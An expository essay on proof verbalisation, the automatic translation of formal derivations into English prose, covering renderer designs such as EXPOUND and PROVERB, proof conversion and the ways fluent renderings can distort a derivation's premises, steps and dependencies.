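# Turning machine proofs into readable text, and what the translation distorts

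## From a formal derivation to a paragraph of English

Proof verbalisation is the automatic translation of formal proofs into ordinary prose. Theorem provers and rule-based reasoning systems record how they reached each conclusion. The record is exact enough for another program to check, but few people can read it. Since the 1970s, researchers have been writing programs, called renderers, that turn these records into English text, called renderings. The work belongs partly to logic and partly to computational linguistics. Renderers persistently drop, join and rearrange things that are separate in the formal record, so a rendering can read well and still misrepresent the reasoning.

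### Derivations, and the case of Rex

A derivation is a set of statements, each of which either is a premise, which the reasoner takes as given, or follows from earlier statements by a named rule. (Logicians also call the inputs to a single step premises, even if they were proved earlier in the derivation.) In *A Human Oriented Proof Presentation Method*, Huang (1989) described a typical line as having a number, the assumptions it depends on, the formula, the name of the rule, and pointers to the lines the rule used. The eight lines below follow that pattern, with the formulas in English.

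| Line | Statement | Rule | Lines used | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rex is a dog | premise | – | 1 |
| 2 | All dogs are mammals | premise | – | 2 |
| 3 | If Rex is a dog, Rex is a mammal | instantiation | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | Rex is a mammal | modus ponens | 1, 3 | 1, 2 |
| 5 | Mammals are warm-blooded unless exceptional | premise (default rule) | – | 5 |
| 6 | Rex is not exceptional | assumption | – | 6 |
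| 7 | If Rex is a mammal and not exceptional, Rex is warm-blooded | instantiation | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | Rex is warm-blooded, by default | modus ponens | 4, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 5, 6 |

The derivation uses only two rules. Instantiation applies a statement about everything to one thing, so A(t) follows from ∀x A(x). Modus ponens derives B from A and "if A then B". A strictly formal derivation would need one more line before the last, joining lines 4 and 6 with "and", because modus ponens requires the whole condition of line 7 as a single statement.

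Line 5 is a default rule, meaning a rule that holds unless there is evidence of an exception. The reasoner has no proof of line 6 and adopts it only because there is no such evidence. If some turns up, the reasoner must withdraw line 6 and also line 8, which depends on it. Line 4 stays, since it depends only on lines 1 and 2.

A renderer that gives each line its own sentence might produce this:

> Rex is a dog. All dogs are mammals. So if Rex is a dog, Rex is a mammal. Therefore Rex is a mammal. Mammals are warm-blooded unless they are exceptional. Assume that Rex is not exceptional. By the rule about mammals, if Rex is a mammal and not exceptional, Rex is warm-blooded. Therefore Rex is warm-blooded, by default.

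Nobody talks like that. A more fluent renderer might produce this:

> Rex is warm-blooded because Rex is a dog and all dogs are mammals.

The short version keeps lines 1 and 2 and most of line 8. Omitting lines 3, 4 and 7 does little harm, since any reader can supply them. Omitting line 5 matters more, because nothing in the sentence now connects mammals with warm blood. Readers fill the gap from what they already know, and they may well assume that all mammals are warm-blooded, which is a stronger claim than the derivation contains. Line 6 and the words "by default" are also missing, so a tentative conclusion looks certain. A reader who later learns that Rex is an exception will find no faulty premise in the text, because it gives only the premises about dogs and mammals, which still hold.

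Even the plodding version leaves out the table's pointers to earlier steps, so a reader has to work out that the last "therefore" draws on the fourth, sixth and seventh sentences together.

### Natural deduction and resolution

Instantiation and modus ponens belong to natural deduction, a proof format whose small rules resemble ordinary argument. Gerhard Gentzen and Stanisław Jaśkowski described it independently in 1934. Most writers distinguish it by its use of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Deduction Systems in Logic* (2021) calls a subproof, a stretch of argument that depends on a temporary assumption. One assumes A, derives B, and concludes "if A then B", which no longer depends on the assumption. Logicians call this discharging the assumption. Discharging line 6 of the Rex derivation would give "if Rex is not exceptional, Rex is warm-blooded", and natural deduction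 supports nothing stronger from the three premises. A default reasoner goes further and concludes that Rex is warm-blooded, a conclusion it can later withdraw.

Many automatic provers search for proofs by resolution, which derives a contradiction from the negation of the conclusion instead of building up to the conclusion as natural deduction does. Its central rule is that "p or r" follows from "p or q" and "not-q or r". A prover first turns all its premises into clauses, which are statements built with only "or" and "not". It then adds the negation of the conclusion and combines clauses until it reaches a contradiction. To reach line 4, such a prover would restate line 2 as "x is not a dog, or x is a mammal" and add "Rex is not a mammal". It would then derive "Rex is a mammal" from lines 1 and 2, which contradicts the statement it added.

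Clauses suit machines because they are uniform. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001), however, converting statements to clauses makes formulas longer, makes the resulting proofs harder for people to read, and loses each statement's original shape, which might have guided the argument. The entry gives the example of proving that something is R, given that everything is P or Q, every P is R, and every Q is R. A naive search takes 21 lines to reach the contradiction and derives one formula six times. Tracing the pointers back from the end shows that only seven of those lines contribute to the result. A better search strategy needs eight lines. What a renderer has to translate therefore depends a good deal on how the prover searched, and research problems can take hundreds of thousands of steps.

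Huang's *Human Oriented Proof Presentation* (1994) gives both a resolution proof and a natural deduction proof of one theorem. The theorem is that if S is a subset of a group, and x·y⁻¹ is in S whenever x and y are, then S contains the inverse of each of its elements. A mathematician would take any a in S and apply the hypothesis twice, first with x = y = a to show that the unit element e is in S, then with x = e and y = a to show that a⁻¹ is in S. The resolution proof is short, with five initial clauses and seven steps, but it is hard to follow. Its first step combines the hypothesis with a second copy of itself, before using a, and produces a string of six alternatives. The fact that e is in S, on which the mathematician's argument depends, never appears as a line in the resolution proof, but it does appear in the natural deduction version, at line 11 of 19.

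Natural deduction thus restores familiar reasoning, but in very small steps. A person takes one step to get from "a is in U" and "U is a subset of F" to "a is in F", where Huang counted eight formal lines. The 19-line proof was also short compared with natural deduction proofs that a program has converted from resolution, which can fill hundreds of lines for fairly simple problems. Proof assistants, in which people write proofs for a machine to check, hide a similar amount of detail. *Verbalization of High-Level Formal Proofs* (Holland-Minkley, Barzilay and Constable, 1999) examines a short proof about integer subtraction in Nuprl, a proof assistant developed at Cornell. The visible proof has eight steps, each a command that sets off many smaller ones, and 674 primitive steps lie underneath.

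Unfamiliar notation is therefore only part of what makes machine proofs hard to read. Alexoudi, Zinn and Bundy (2004), in *English Summaries of Mathematical Proofs*, point out that the proofs contain so much detail that even experienced readers cannot easily find the key definitions and lemmas. Translating every line into English would remove the notation but not reduce the detail.

### The four stages of a renderer

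Most renderers, in some form, rewrite the proof, choose what to include, put it in order, and find the words. Researchers in language generation often divide the work in two instead, between a planner that determines "what to say" and a generator that determines "how to say it". The planner then handles choosing and ordering, while rewriting may happen before planning or as part of it.

The system first rewrites the proof, because the prover's own format may be unsuitable as a basis for prose. In Huang's 1989 design, the prover produced refutations, a colleague's program converted them to natural deduction, and the text planner worked from the result. The two kinds of proof do not correspond one to one, so the conversion amounts to proving the theorem again with help from the first proof, as Huang acknowledges. Some systems also rewrite for style. According to *Proof Explanation and Revision*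 (1987), a prover called X, from the University of Pennsylvania, could sometimes turn an indirect proof into a direct one. Huang's later renderer, PROVERB, merges small steps into larger ones.

The second job is to decide which premises, rule names and intermediate results the reader needs. Huang's *Planning Argumentative Texts* gives an example from PROVERB, a program that records this decision by labelling each ingredient of a step before it generates any English. The step derives "a is an element of F" from "a is an element of U" and "U is a subset of F", by the definition of subset. PROVERB labels the first premise "explicit" and labels the second premise and the definition "omit", which produces the sentence "Since a is an element of U, a is an element of F." On its own, this is a bad inference because it omits the relation between U and F. It works only for a reader who remembers from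 earlier in the text that U is a subset of F.

Ordering is a problem because a derivation branches, and the text has to put its steps in a single sequence. Line 8 of the Rex derivation depends on three separate strands, which end in lines 4, 6 and 7. The only logical requirement is that each line come after the lines it uses, which allows 315 orders for the eight lines. Most of them would read oddly. For example, the text could open with the assumption that Rex is not exceptional, several sentences before it explains why exceptions matter.

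The last step, choosing the words, is often done with templates, which are stock phrases with slots for names and formulas. ClamNL, which Alexoudi and colleagues built to render proofs by induction, has more than 400. Templates are predictable, but they use ordinary English words such as "so" and "since", which have no exact logical definition. In *Practical Foundations of Mathematics*, Taylor shows how to translate between formal rules and everyday prose, and warns that the translation cannot be precise.

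All four stages can shorten a proof. In Huang's running example from 1989, the planner reduced 47 formal lines to 14 units, each worth about a sentence. Language models now do much of this work and usually combine the stages, so they leave no labelled list of omissions.

### EXPOUND and near-direct translation

According to Huang, the first attempt to turn natural deduction proofs into natural language was EXPOUND, which Daniel Chester published in 1976. Nearly all of its processing is in the third stage. The program takes a finished proof, builds a graph of which steps depend on which, and uses the graph to put the steps in a coherent order. It then translates the steps one at a time from templates, without regard to the sentences on either side.

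EXPOUND selects content by a fixed policy. Holland-Minkley and colleagues report that the program always drops certain low-level inferences, and for others mentions the step but omits the details. Applying such a policy to the Rex proof might delete every instantiation. This would remove lines 3 and 7 and improve the text with almost nothing lost. But the same policy would also delete instantiations from proofs where the choice of instance was the clever part. In the proof of the subgroup theorem, for example, the whole idea is to put a in place of both x and y.

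A system from the following decade shows how little machinery the approach needs. Felty and Hager (1988), in *Explaining Modal Logic Proofs*, attached a small text-building function to each inference rule of X. The function for modus ponens writes "By modus ponens we have B" and then adds the text for the rest of the proof. The function for an argument by cases writes that there are two cases, inserts the text for each, and ends with "in either case". Running the functions over the whole proof gives the complete explanation. The output for one short theorem has six sentences, two of which only state which object replaces a variable. Felty and Hager remark that an experienced logician would probably leave those two out. Changing one function removes them. Each sentence can be traced to one rule, which helps anyone checking the text against the proof.

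Near-direct translation produces text that is hard to read. Huang (1993), in *The Presentation of Proofs at the Assertion Level*, objected that EXPOUND translates only steps at the level of natural deduction rules, which makes its texts tedious. He thought this tolerable for toy proofs of under a dozen lines but intolerable for realistic ones of several hundred. Huang designed a rival system, PROVERB, but Alexoudi and colleagues, who had no stake in it, reached much the same conclusion about the first generation of renderers, finding their output more readable than the machine proof but still obscure. Pruning began early, though. Nakanishi et al. (1979), in *An Automatic Theorem Prover Generating a Proof in Natural Language*, described a prover for properties of recursive programs that writes English as it walks through its proof tree, leaving out redundant and trivial statements.

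### Who reads the result

Mathematicians and engineers are one audience for readable proofs, and students are another. Hardware and software verification has produced large libraries of formal mathematics, which Holland-Minkley and colleagues wanted to make readable to people without training in the notation, including students. A student may need the same instantiation steps that bore an expert, so no single level of detail will suit both.

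Rule-based systems have a wider audience. In *Explanatory Text Planning in Logic Based Systems*, de Souza and Nunes (1992) argued that people can make full use of such a system only if its interface shows them its reasoning in a form they can understand. *Applying a Model of Text Comprehension to Automated Verbalizations of EL Derivations*, by Perleth, Schiller and Glimm, is concerned with people who use ontologies (formal catalogues of concepts and their relations) but cannot read the formal language used to write them. Cyc, a very large store of everyday facts and rules, also generates English explanations of its reasoning. In *Toward Generating Natural-Language Explanations of Modal-Logic Proofs*, Giancola, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu (2023) held that trust in an artificial agent requires explanations that are both logically correct and understandable to people.

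Developers of an expert system need the path that the program actually took, but Huang thinks most end users care more about a convincing argument for the conclusion than about the original argument, which is often obscure. That may be right for someone who wants to learn why a theorem is true, but it is wrong for an auditor who has to find out why a system turned down a loan application, because even a sound argument for the refusal doesn't help if the system refused on other grounds.

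## What it means for a rendering to be faithful

A rendering written for the loan auditor could get part of the system's reasoning right and part of it wrong, so asking whether a text is faithful is of little use unless we specify in what respect. We can distinguish five respects: the statement, the premises, the steps, the dependencies between steps, and the identity of the proof. Each of the texts below gets some things about the Rex derivation right and others wrong.

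### Five demands, tested on Rex

**Statement.** The text must state what the derivation proves, neither more nor less.

> It is certain that Rex is warm-blooded. Rex is a dog, and all dogs are mammals, so Rex is a mammal. Mammals are warm-blooded unless they are exceptional. Assuming that Rex is not exceptional, Rex is warm-blooded by default.

The opening sentence is the only part that does not match the derivation. It is wrong because line 8 holds only by default. Many people read only the answer, so the mistake matters even though the correct version comes a few lines later.

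**Premises.** The text must rest the conclusion on the same premises, and give each premise the same standing.

> Rex is a dog, and all dogs are mammals, so Rex is a mammal. Mammals are warm-blooded unless they are exceptional, and tests show that Rex is not exceptional. So Rex is warm-blooded by default.

Here the text gets the conclusion and the structure of the argument right, but it presents line 6 as a test result, when the reasoner adopted it only for lack of contrary evidence. Anyone who believed the text would be slower to give up the conclusion. Renderers probably more often leave a premise out altogether, as happened in the one-sentence version of the Rex proof.

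**Steps.** Each step in the text must be valid, and it must be present in the derivation.

> Rex is a dog, and all dogs are mammals, so Rex is a mammal. Mammals are warm-blooded unless they are exceptional, so most mammals are warm-blooded. Assuming that Rex is not exceptional, Rex is warm-blooded by default.

The remark about most mammals is not a valid inference, because a default rule implies nothing about proportions, and it does not appear in the derivation. Few readers would object, since the remark happens to be true and nothing later depends on it. "So at least one mammal is a dog" would have been a valid step, but it isn't in the derivation either.

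Validity and presence can also conflict. If a bug in the prover lets through an invalid step, a faithful text has to show that step unchanged, because silently repairing it would hide the bug. Faithfulness does allow omissions, since otherwise only a line-by-line version would be acceptable.

**Dependencies.** The text must show which statements rest on which.

> Assume that Rex is not exceptional. Then, since Rex is a dog and all dogs are mammals, Rex is a mammal. Mammals are warm-blooded unless they are exceptional, so Rex is warm-blooded by default.

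This text has the right conclusion, premises and steps, and its order is legitimate because line 6 uses no earlier line. But the word "then" makes "Rex is a mammal" look like a consequence of the assumption. A reader who later learned that Rex was exceptional might give up line 4 along with line 8, although line 4 would still hold.

**Identity.** The text must recount this proof and not another proof of the same result.

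> All dogs are mammals, and mammals are warm-blooded unless they are exceptional, so dogs are warm-blooded unless they are exceptional. Rex is a dog. Assuming that Rex is not exceptional, Rex is warm-blooded by default.

This is a good argument from the same premises to the same conclusion, and arguably a neater one. But it uses a general rule about dogs that the reasoner never derived, and it never establishes that Rex is a mammal. Someone who relied on it would expect the system to have that rule available for other dogs.

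A text can fail on identity even if it contains no wrong steps. If it lists only the four supporting statements and the conclusion, it could be a rendering of either the actual proof or the one about dogs. To meet the demand, a text needs enough intermediate results to distinguish the actual proof from the alternatives.

### Could a fluent reader infer more?

A criterion from the 2004 Halo study catches several of these failures. Teams in the study translated English examination questions into the formal languages of their question-answering systems, and a committee checked the translations for fidelity. A translation violated fidelity if an imaginary student, fluent in both English and the formal language, could infer additional facts from the formal version. Those facts might come from details the translation added or from one it omitted.

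Leaving out an exception or condition makes a statement stronger, so a reader can infer more from it. In the Rex derivation, for example, removing "unless exceptional" from line 5 leaves the rule "mammals are warm-blooded", which covers every mammal, including the exceptional ones.

Halo's criterion covered only extra facts on the formal side. A rendering has to be checked both for things the fluent student could infer from the text that the derivation doesn't support, and for things the derivation supports that the student couldn't get from the text. The one-sentence version of the Rex proof does badly on both, because it lets the student infer an unqualified conclusion and hides the assumption behind it.

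The criterion would also catch the remark about most mammals. It would miss the detour through a rule about dogs, because two proofs from the same premises support the same facts about Rex, and it would miss the misplaced "then" for a similar reason. It would catch both if the facts the student may infer included facts about the derivation itself, such as "line 4 does not depend on line 6". With that extension the criterion covers all five demands, at least for an ideal reader. Real readers overlook some inferences and make others that the text doesn't support, so they may still misunderstand a rendering that passes the test.

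### Readable, persuasive and true are different things

*Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (Moore and Paris, 1991) lists fidelity and naturalness as separate items among nine requirements for a good explanation component. A program can easily meet one without the other. An early version of the Digitalis Advisor, an MIT program that helped physicians set doses of the heart drug digitalis, described what it did accurately but explained it poorly, because it translated its code and the record of running it directly into English. In one case it reported adding myxedema, a thyroid disorder, to the "present and correctable conditions", removing it from the "degradable conditions", and setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) notes that much of this is record keeping, which would mystify a physician. A reader gets only a hint that the program is about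 to lower the dose.

Persuasiveness can work against faithfulness, because a faithful rendering of bad reasoning should make readers less willing to accept its conclusion. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, warned that an explanation may leave users happy with a conclusion without giving them what they would need to refute it, and judged explanations by whether the user could act on the conclusion or refute it. Lacave and Díez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, similarly argued that without explanations, users cannot reject a system's advice when it is wrong and hesitate to accept it when it is right.

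A true conclusion does not show that a text is faithful. If a system's knowledge base held the false statements "all dogs are reptiles" and "all reptiles are warm-blooded", the system could validly derive that Rex, a dog, is warm-blooded, which is true. A faithful text would mention reptiles. A renderer that changed "reptiles" to "mammals" would make the text truer but less faithful, and readers would not discover the errors in the knowledge base.

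### The argument for trusting a computed text

There is a short argument for trusting renderings: the derivation is correct, a program computes the text from it, so readers can trust the text. The argument needs a further premise that usually goes unstated. In full, it runs:

1. The derivation is correct.
2. A program computes the text from that derivation.
3. Any text that a program computes from a correct derivation describes that derivation correctly.
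4. Therefore readers can trust the text.

*The derivation is correct.* This usually means that every step follows by a rule, but the premises may still be false. Expert systems, which imitate the judgement of human specialists, mostly run on rules of thumb. Swartout pointed out that such rules do well in most cases but may give wrong results in unusual ones, and that the rationale behind them may be faulty. A derivation can also correctly answer the wrong question, the risk Halo's committee was guarding against. Similarly, a proof assistant checks that the formal statement follows, but a person still has to judge whether it is the statement the mathematician had in mind.

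*A program computes the text from that derivation.* Sometimes a programmer writes the text in advance and the program only displays it. Swartout objected to this "canned text" because people can change the code and the text independently. For example, the old Digitalis Advisor lowered the dose if the patient's serum calcium was above 10. If a programmer had written "calcium is above 10" as canned text for that rule and a colleague later raised the threshold to 11, the explanation would be false and the system would not detect the error. Moore and Paris extended the objection to templates. That seems a little harsh, because a template with a slot for the threshold would pick up the new number, though the fixed words around the slot could still go out of date.

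Faithfulness may also depend on whether the text presents the derivation the program used. *WhyNot* (Chalupsky and Russ, 2002), a paper on debugging failed queries, describes three ways a reasoning system can obtain a proof to explain. The inference engine may record the proof as it answers the query, or run the query again in an "explanation mode". Or the system may generate a proof independently of how the engine reached its answer. In that case, the text still comes from a derivation, but perhaps not the one behind the answer.

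A program can compute text from a correct derivation and still describe the derivation incorrectly. It could, for example, print only every second line. More realistically, a template that turned every assumption A into "Assume A. Then" would produce the misleading dependency in the Rex example every time it ran.

Even a near-direct translation, in which each piece of English comes from one piece of the formal record, can mislead the reader. Swartout granted that explanations made directly from code are sure to be consistent with it. But they also reuse the names in the code, so if a programmer has given a variable a misleading name, the explanation will repeat it.

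If someone has shown that a renderer never drops or alters a premise, readers can rely on its texts for the premises. They would need separate grounds for relying on those texts for the steps or the dependencies.

### Reconstructive explanation

Michael Wick and William Thompson thought that departing from the system's own reasoning, which the discussion so far treats as a fault, could be a merit. In *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992), they complained that most explanations were little more than traces of the problem-solving steps, which suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than the people who used it. In *Reconstructive Explanation*, they wrote that an effective explanation often has to reorganise the line of reasoning substantially and add information to support the result.

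There is a good case for letting a rendering depart from how the machine found the proof, because people explain their own work this way. Experts do not remember many of the details of how they solved a problem. When asked, they combine a partial memory with other knowledge, such as textbook material, to build a coherent account. *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving* (Wick, 1994) suggests that this freedom may be part of why human explanations are so good. Similarly, mathematicians may reach a theorem through months of false starts and then publish a clean proof that mentions none of them. Readers don't consider this dishonest, because they want to know why the theorem holds.

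Wick would let an explainer substitute an easier approach when the system's own strategy is too complicated for the user. Southwick went further and held that an explanation need not be completely true, as long as it is useful within the user's own picture of the subject. For instance, children learn about centrifugal force, although physicists do not count it as a true force.

A second argument for the system's conclusion may even be more useful than a faithful report of the system's own reasoning, which repeats any mistakes in it. Wick noted that an explainer trying to justify a rule the system learned from experience may find exceptions that the learning process missed. A hypothesis is also more credible when several methods support it.

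Wick and Thompson built a prototype called REX. As Lacave and Díez described it, the expert system supplies clues about its reasoning, and a filter selects which ones to pass on. An explanation module with its own store of knowledge then looks for concepts that justify those clues, and another module puts the result into words. Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, described a tool that works without even such clues, ignoring the record of the problem-solving and reconstructing possible lines of reasoning.

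Moore and Paris took the opposite position. They held that people can trust an explanation only if it accurately reflects the system's knowledge and reasoning, so the program has to build the text from the same knowledge it used to solve the problem. Suppose a medical program lowers a patient's dose because of a faulty rule, and the explainer finds a respectable textbook reason for lowering doses in patients of that kind. The physician agrees with the textbook reason, so the faulty rule goes uncorrected and may later lower the dose of a patient for whom no such reason exists.

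A second argument counts as extra evidence only if the explainer might have failed to find one. Wick described the explainer's task as "reconstructing plausible connections" between elements of the system's reasoning, and a program that starts from the answer and looks for plausible support will often find some for a wrong answer too. This problem is less serious in mathematics, because a valid second proof establishes the theorem whatever the system did, but somebody still has to check that the proof is valid.

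A system can offer more than a bare trace without inventing a new argument. Swartout thought that traces explain badly because programs do not contain the reasons for their rules, just as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. In XPLAIN, Swartout's replacement for the old Digitalis Advisor, an automatic programmer writes the advisory program and records why it wrote each part. It starts with the goal of administering digitalis and breaks it into smaller goals, including anticipating toxicity. For that goal it has a general principle that if a patient shows a finding that makes a drug more dangerous, the dose should be reduced. It searches a model of causes and effects for such findings, gets high calcium and low potassium, and writes a check for each.

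When a physician asks why the program asks for the potassium level, XPLAIN can trace the check back through this record. It answers that low potassium and digitalis both increase the heart's "automaticity", the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker, and that this may cause a dangerous rhythm. This textbook reason is also why the program contains the check. In *Explainable Expert Systems*, Paris described a later system on the same plan, which advises people on improving their Lisp programs. For example, it recommends replacing one command with a more general one to make the program easier to maintain. Paris acknowledged that some users will disagree, and considered the rationale especially important to them because it shows why the system made the recommendation.

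The dispute is partly about which reader to serve. A reconstruction may suit someone who wants to know why a theorem is true, but not someone auditing the proof. It does harm mainly when readers mistake it for a report of the system's own reasoning, and clearly labeling it as a reconstruction could prevent most of that.

### One text, many derivations

Deciding whether a text recounts a particular proof or a different one requires some idea of what makes two proofs the same. Philosophers of mathematics have approached this by starting with written proofs rather than formal ones, asking whether the proofs that mathematicians write correspond to formal derivations at all.

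In 2004 Jody Azzouni proposed the derivation-indicator view, on which an ordinary proof indicates a derivation that a machine could check, even if nobody ever writes the derivation down. This would explain why mathematicians agree so readily about which proofs are correct. Yehuda Rav had already argued in 1999 that proofs carry methods and ideas that derivations lack, and that nobody can recover the meaning from the symbols once formalisation has removed it. In 2015 Fenner Tanswell objected that each informal proof corresponds to many derivations, which makes it hard to see how any particular one could account for the proof's correctness. In 2021 Jeremy Avigad defended the standard view, on which an informal proof is correct if a suitable derivation exists, and described how mathematicians reliably meet that standard in practice.

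A renderer starts from a particular derivation, but readers may not be able to tell which one from the text alone, so Tanswell's point applies here too. "Rex is a dog, and all dogs are mammals, so Rex is a mammal" fits the eight-line derivation, which instantiates the general statement and then applies modus ponens. It fits equally well a derivation in another system that has a single rule for the whole inference. Few readers would want ordinary prose to distinguish the two.

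Avigad's standard works for judging whether a proof is correct, but it is too weak to determine whether two proofs are the same. The text that goes through a rule about dogs has a valid derivation, but not the one the system produced.

Rav's argument bears on how much a renderer can recover. The resolution proof of the subgroup theorem lacks the fact that the mathematician's argument depends on. A renderer that added it would give the reader a better but different proof. However, the natural deduction version keeps that fact, so Rav's claim looks too sweeping. How much of an argument survives formalisation seems to depend a good deal on the format.

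Proof assistants do not settle what counts as faithful either. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, illustrate this with Euclid's theorem that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides. Euclid supposes that one of the sides is longer, cuts it down to the length of the other, and derives a contradiction. A shorter proof reflects the triangle across an axis through its apex. Lean accepts both, although the shorter one uses none of Euclid's reasoning. Mao and colleagues, who work on turning prose into Lean, consider complete faithfulness unattainable because a formal proof has to fill gaps that the written proof leaves open. A renderer has to leave gaps instead, since a text without any would be little more than the derivation in English.

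To judge whether a text recounts this proof, we therefore need to state what counts as the same proof. A workable standard might require the same premises, the same main intermediate results with the same links between them, and the same overall strategy, such as a direct argument or an argument by contradiction. A text that merges lines 3 and 4 of the Rex derivation into one step meets this standard. The text with the rule about dogs fails because it replaces "Rex is a mammal" with a different intermediate result. For a reader who only wants to know which facts to verify, it would be enough to require the same premises, and the text about dogs would then pass.

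## Replacing the proof and merging its steps

Many renderers change a proof's strategy or intermediate results before writing any English. The renderer, or a program that runs before it, turns the prover's refutation into a natural deduction proof and may then merge small steps into larger ones. Both changes usually make the text easier to read, but either can produce a proof that the prover never found.

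### Converting a small refutation

To show that Rex is a mammal, a resolution prover might produce the following refutation. It starts from the negated conclusion, but it could equally well start by combining R1 and R2.

| Line | Clause | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Rex is a dog | premise |
| R2 | x is not a dog, or x is a mammal | premise |
| R3 | Rex is not a mammal | negated conclusion |
| R4 | Rex is not a dog | R2 and R3, with x = Rex |
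| R5 | contradiction | R1 and R4 |

A converter that keeps this order has to derive R4 by natural deduction, where the usual way to prove a negative statement is to assume the positive one and reach a contradiction. But R4 also depends on R3, which is already an assumption made in order to reach a contradiction. One proof by contradiction therefore ends up inside another:

1. Rex is a dog. (Premise)
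2. All dogs are mammals. (Premise)
3. Assume that Rex is not a mammal.
4. If Rex is a dog, Rex is a mammal. (Instantiation, from line 2)
5. Assume that Rex is a dog.
6. Rex is a mammal. (Modus ponens, from lines 4 and 5)
7. Lines 3 and 6 contradict each other.
8. So Rex is not a dog. (Discharging line 5)
9. Lines 1 and 8 contradict each other.
10. So Rex is a mammal. (Discharging line 3)

Every step is valid, but the direct proof needs only four lines. Line 5 assumes that Rex is a dog, which line 1 already states, and line 6 reaches the conclusion four lines before the proof ends. A reader of the English version would wonder why the text assumes what it has just stated.

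Real converters have had the same trouble. *Translating Machine-Generated Resolution Proofs into ND-Proofs at the Assertion Level* (Huang, 1999) describes the standard procedure of the time, which broke the premises and the conclusion into literals (basic statements or their negations) and derived the theorem through "multiple levels of proofs by contradiction". Because the procedure followed the mathematical argument that a conversion always exists, it was guaranteed to produce a proof, but not necessarily a readable one.

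Indirect arguments can also enter when a converter splits a proof into cases. Applied to Rex, R2 means that either Rex is not a dog or Rex is a mammal. If Rex is a mammal, the proof is finished. If Rex is not a dog, this contradicts R1, and anything follows from a contradiction, including that Rex is a mammal. Lingenfelder (1988), in *Structuring Computer Generated Proofs*, called this an "extra and unnecessary proof by contradiction". It arises when one case contradicts the premises and is unrelated to the theorem.

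### The converter's choices

Lingenfelder's converter works backwards from the theorem. The proof starts as a single line justified by the refutation. The converter replaces that line with simpler ones and divides the refutation among them, until every line follows by a natural deduction rule.

The program's first steps in proving the subgroup theorem are automatic. To prove an "if" statement, it assumes the "if" part, and to prove something about every element of S, it picks an arbitrary element a. It then has to prove that a⁻¹ is in S, using the group axioms, the hypothesis about S and the assumption that a is in S. No automatic rule applies at that point, so the program has to choose its next step using a heuristic, or rule of thumb.

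The program treats the refutation as a graph whose nodes are clauses and whose links join literals that cancel each other. If cutting one link would divide the graph into two substantial parts, the fact at that link may make a good lemma. In the subgroup refutation, no link qualifies at first, because cutting any one either separates a trivial part or does not divide the graph. The program therefore makes three copies of the clause "a is in S". One link now qualifies, and it gives the lemma that the unit element e is in S, which becomes line 8 of a 16-line proof.

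This fact does not appear explicitly in the resolution proof. The converter recovered it from the pattern of links. That is impressive, but a reader could easily mistake the lemma for an important step in the prover's search.

To decide which parts of a proof are trivial, Lingenfelder started from a definition by the logician Martin Davis. On this definition, an inference is obvious if justifying it takes at most one instance of each clause. The whole subgroup proof is not obvious because it uses the hypothesis about S twice, but the parts before and after the lemma are each obvious. Lingenfelder also considered the length of a part and what the reader already knows.

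The choices can affect the proof's strategy as well as its lemmas. In another of Lingenfelder's examples, the same link gives either a lemma or a proof by cases, depending on which clauses come from the negated theorem. Cases are sometimes the better option. According to *Proof Transformation with Built-in Equality Predicate* (Lingenfelder and Präcklein, 1990), they are very often the only way to use a conditional equation without a proof by contradiction.

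Lingenfelder's earlier account of the procedure, *Transformation of Refutation Graphs into Natural Deduction Proofs* (1986), emphasized style more than theory. Huang objected that heuristics of this kind require a complex search and give unpredictable results.

The refutation fixes part of the natural deduction proof. *An Integration of Resolution and Natural Deduction Theorem Proving* describes a system that treats a refutation as a type and natural deduction proofs as objects of that type, much as 3 and 7 are both integers. The type mainly records which terms replace the variables in each formula, such as x and y in the subgroup theorem. Many arrangements of the argument can use the same replacements, so a converter can preserve them and still produce a proof with a different structure.

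### Reversing the refutation instead

A converter can avoid most of these choices by turning the refutation into a direct proof. *Redirecting Proofs by Contradiction* (Blanchette, 2013) describes a program that first marks every statement that depends on the negated conclusion. In the Rex refutation, these are R3, R4 and the contradiction. The program then reverses each inference that involves a marked statement, using the principle that if A implies B, then not-B implies not-A.

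The step to R4 used R2 to go from "Rex is not a mammal" to "Rex is not a dog". Its reversal also uses R2, but goes from "Rex is a dog" to "Rex is a mammal". The last step went from "Rex is not a dog" to a contradiction with R1, and its reversal takes "Rex is a dog" from R1. Read in the opposite order, the reversed steps give "Rex is a dog, so Rex is a mammal".

Reversing an inference that uses two marked statements produces an "or", because at least one of them must be false, so the direct proof has to consider cases. Apart from the extra steps that introduce cases, each inference in the refutation becomes exactly one inference in the direct proof.

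The result is still not strictly the same proof, because an indirect argument has become direct and intermediate results have been replaced by their negations. But someone who knows the method can trace each step back to the refutation, which is much harder with a heuristic conversion.

Blanchette's method is part of Sledgehammer, a tool that lets users of the proof assistant Isabelle call outside provers. Isabelle does not accept the outside prover's result unchecked, so Sledgehammer usually gives Metis, a less powerful prover, a list of the lemmas the outside prover used, and Metis searches for its own proof. In *Semi-intelligible Isar Proofs from Machine-Generated Proofs*, Blanchette, Böhme and colleagues give an example about unions of sets in which one line that calls Metis with four lemmas replaces a translated proof with six assumptions and seven inferences. The line doesn't show the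 user any of the reasoning, and Metis may have found a different proof.

For harder theorems, Sledgehammer writes out intermediate steps, each of which Metis or a similar method still has to justify. Sledgehammer then merges steps where it can. This re-proving protects users against bugs in the outside provers. A proof that Isabelle has checked is better for users who want to rely on the theorem in Isabelle, but anyone looking for a bug in the outside prover needs that prover's own proof.

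Some explanation programs work without a derivation. *Justification Oriented Proofs in OWL*, by Horridge, Parsia and Sattler, describes a program that explains conclusions drawn from ontologies in OWL, a standard ontology language. The reasoner is a black box, used only to check whether a statement follows. The program starts from a minimal set of axioms that implies the conclusion and adds lemmas that make the argument simpler by some measure of complexity.

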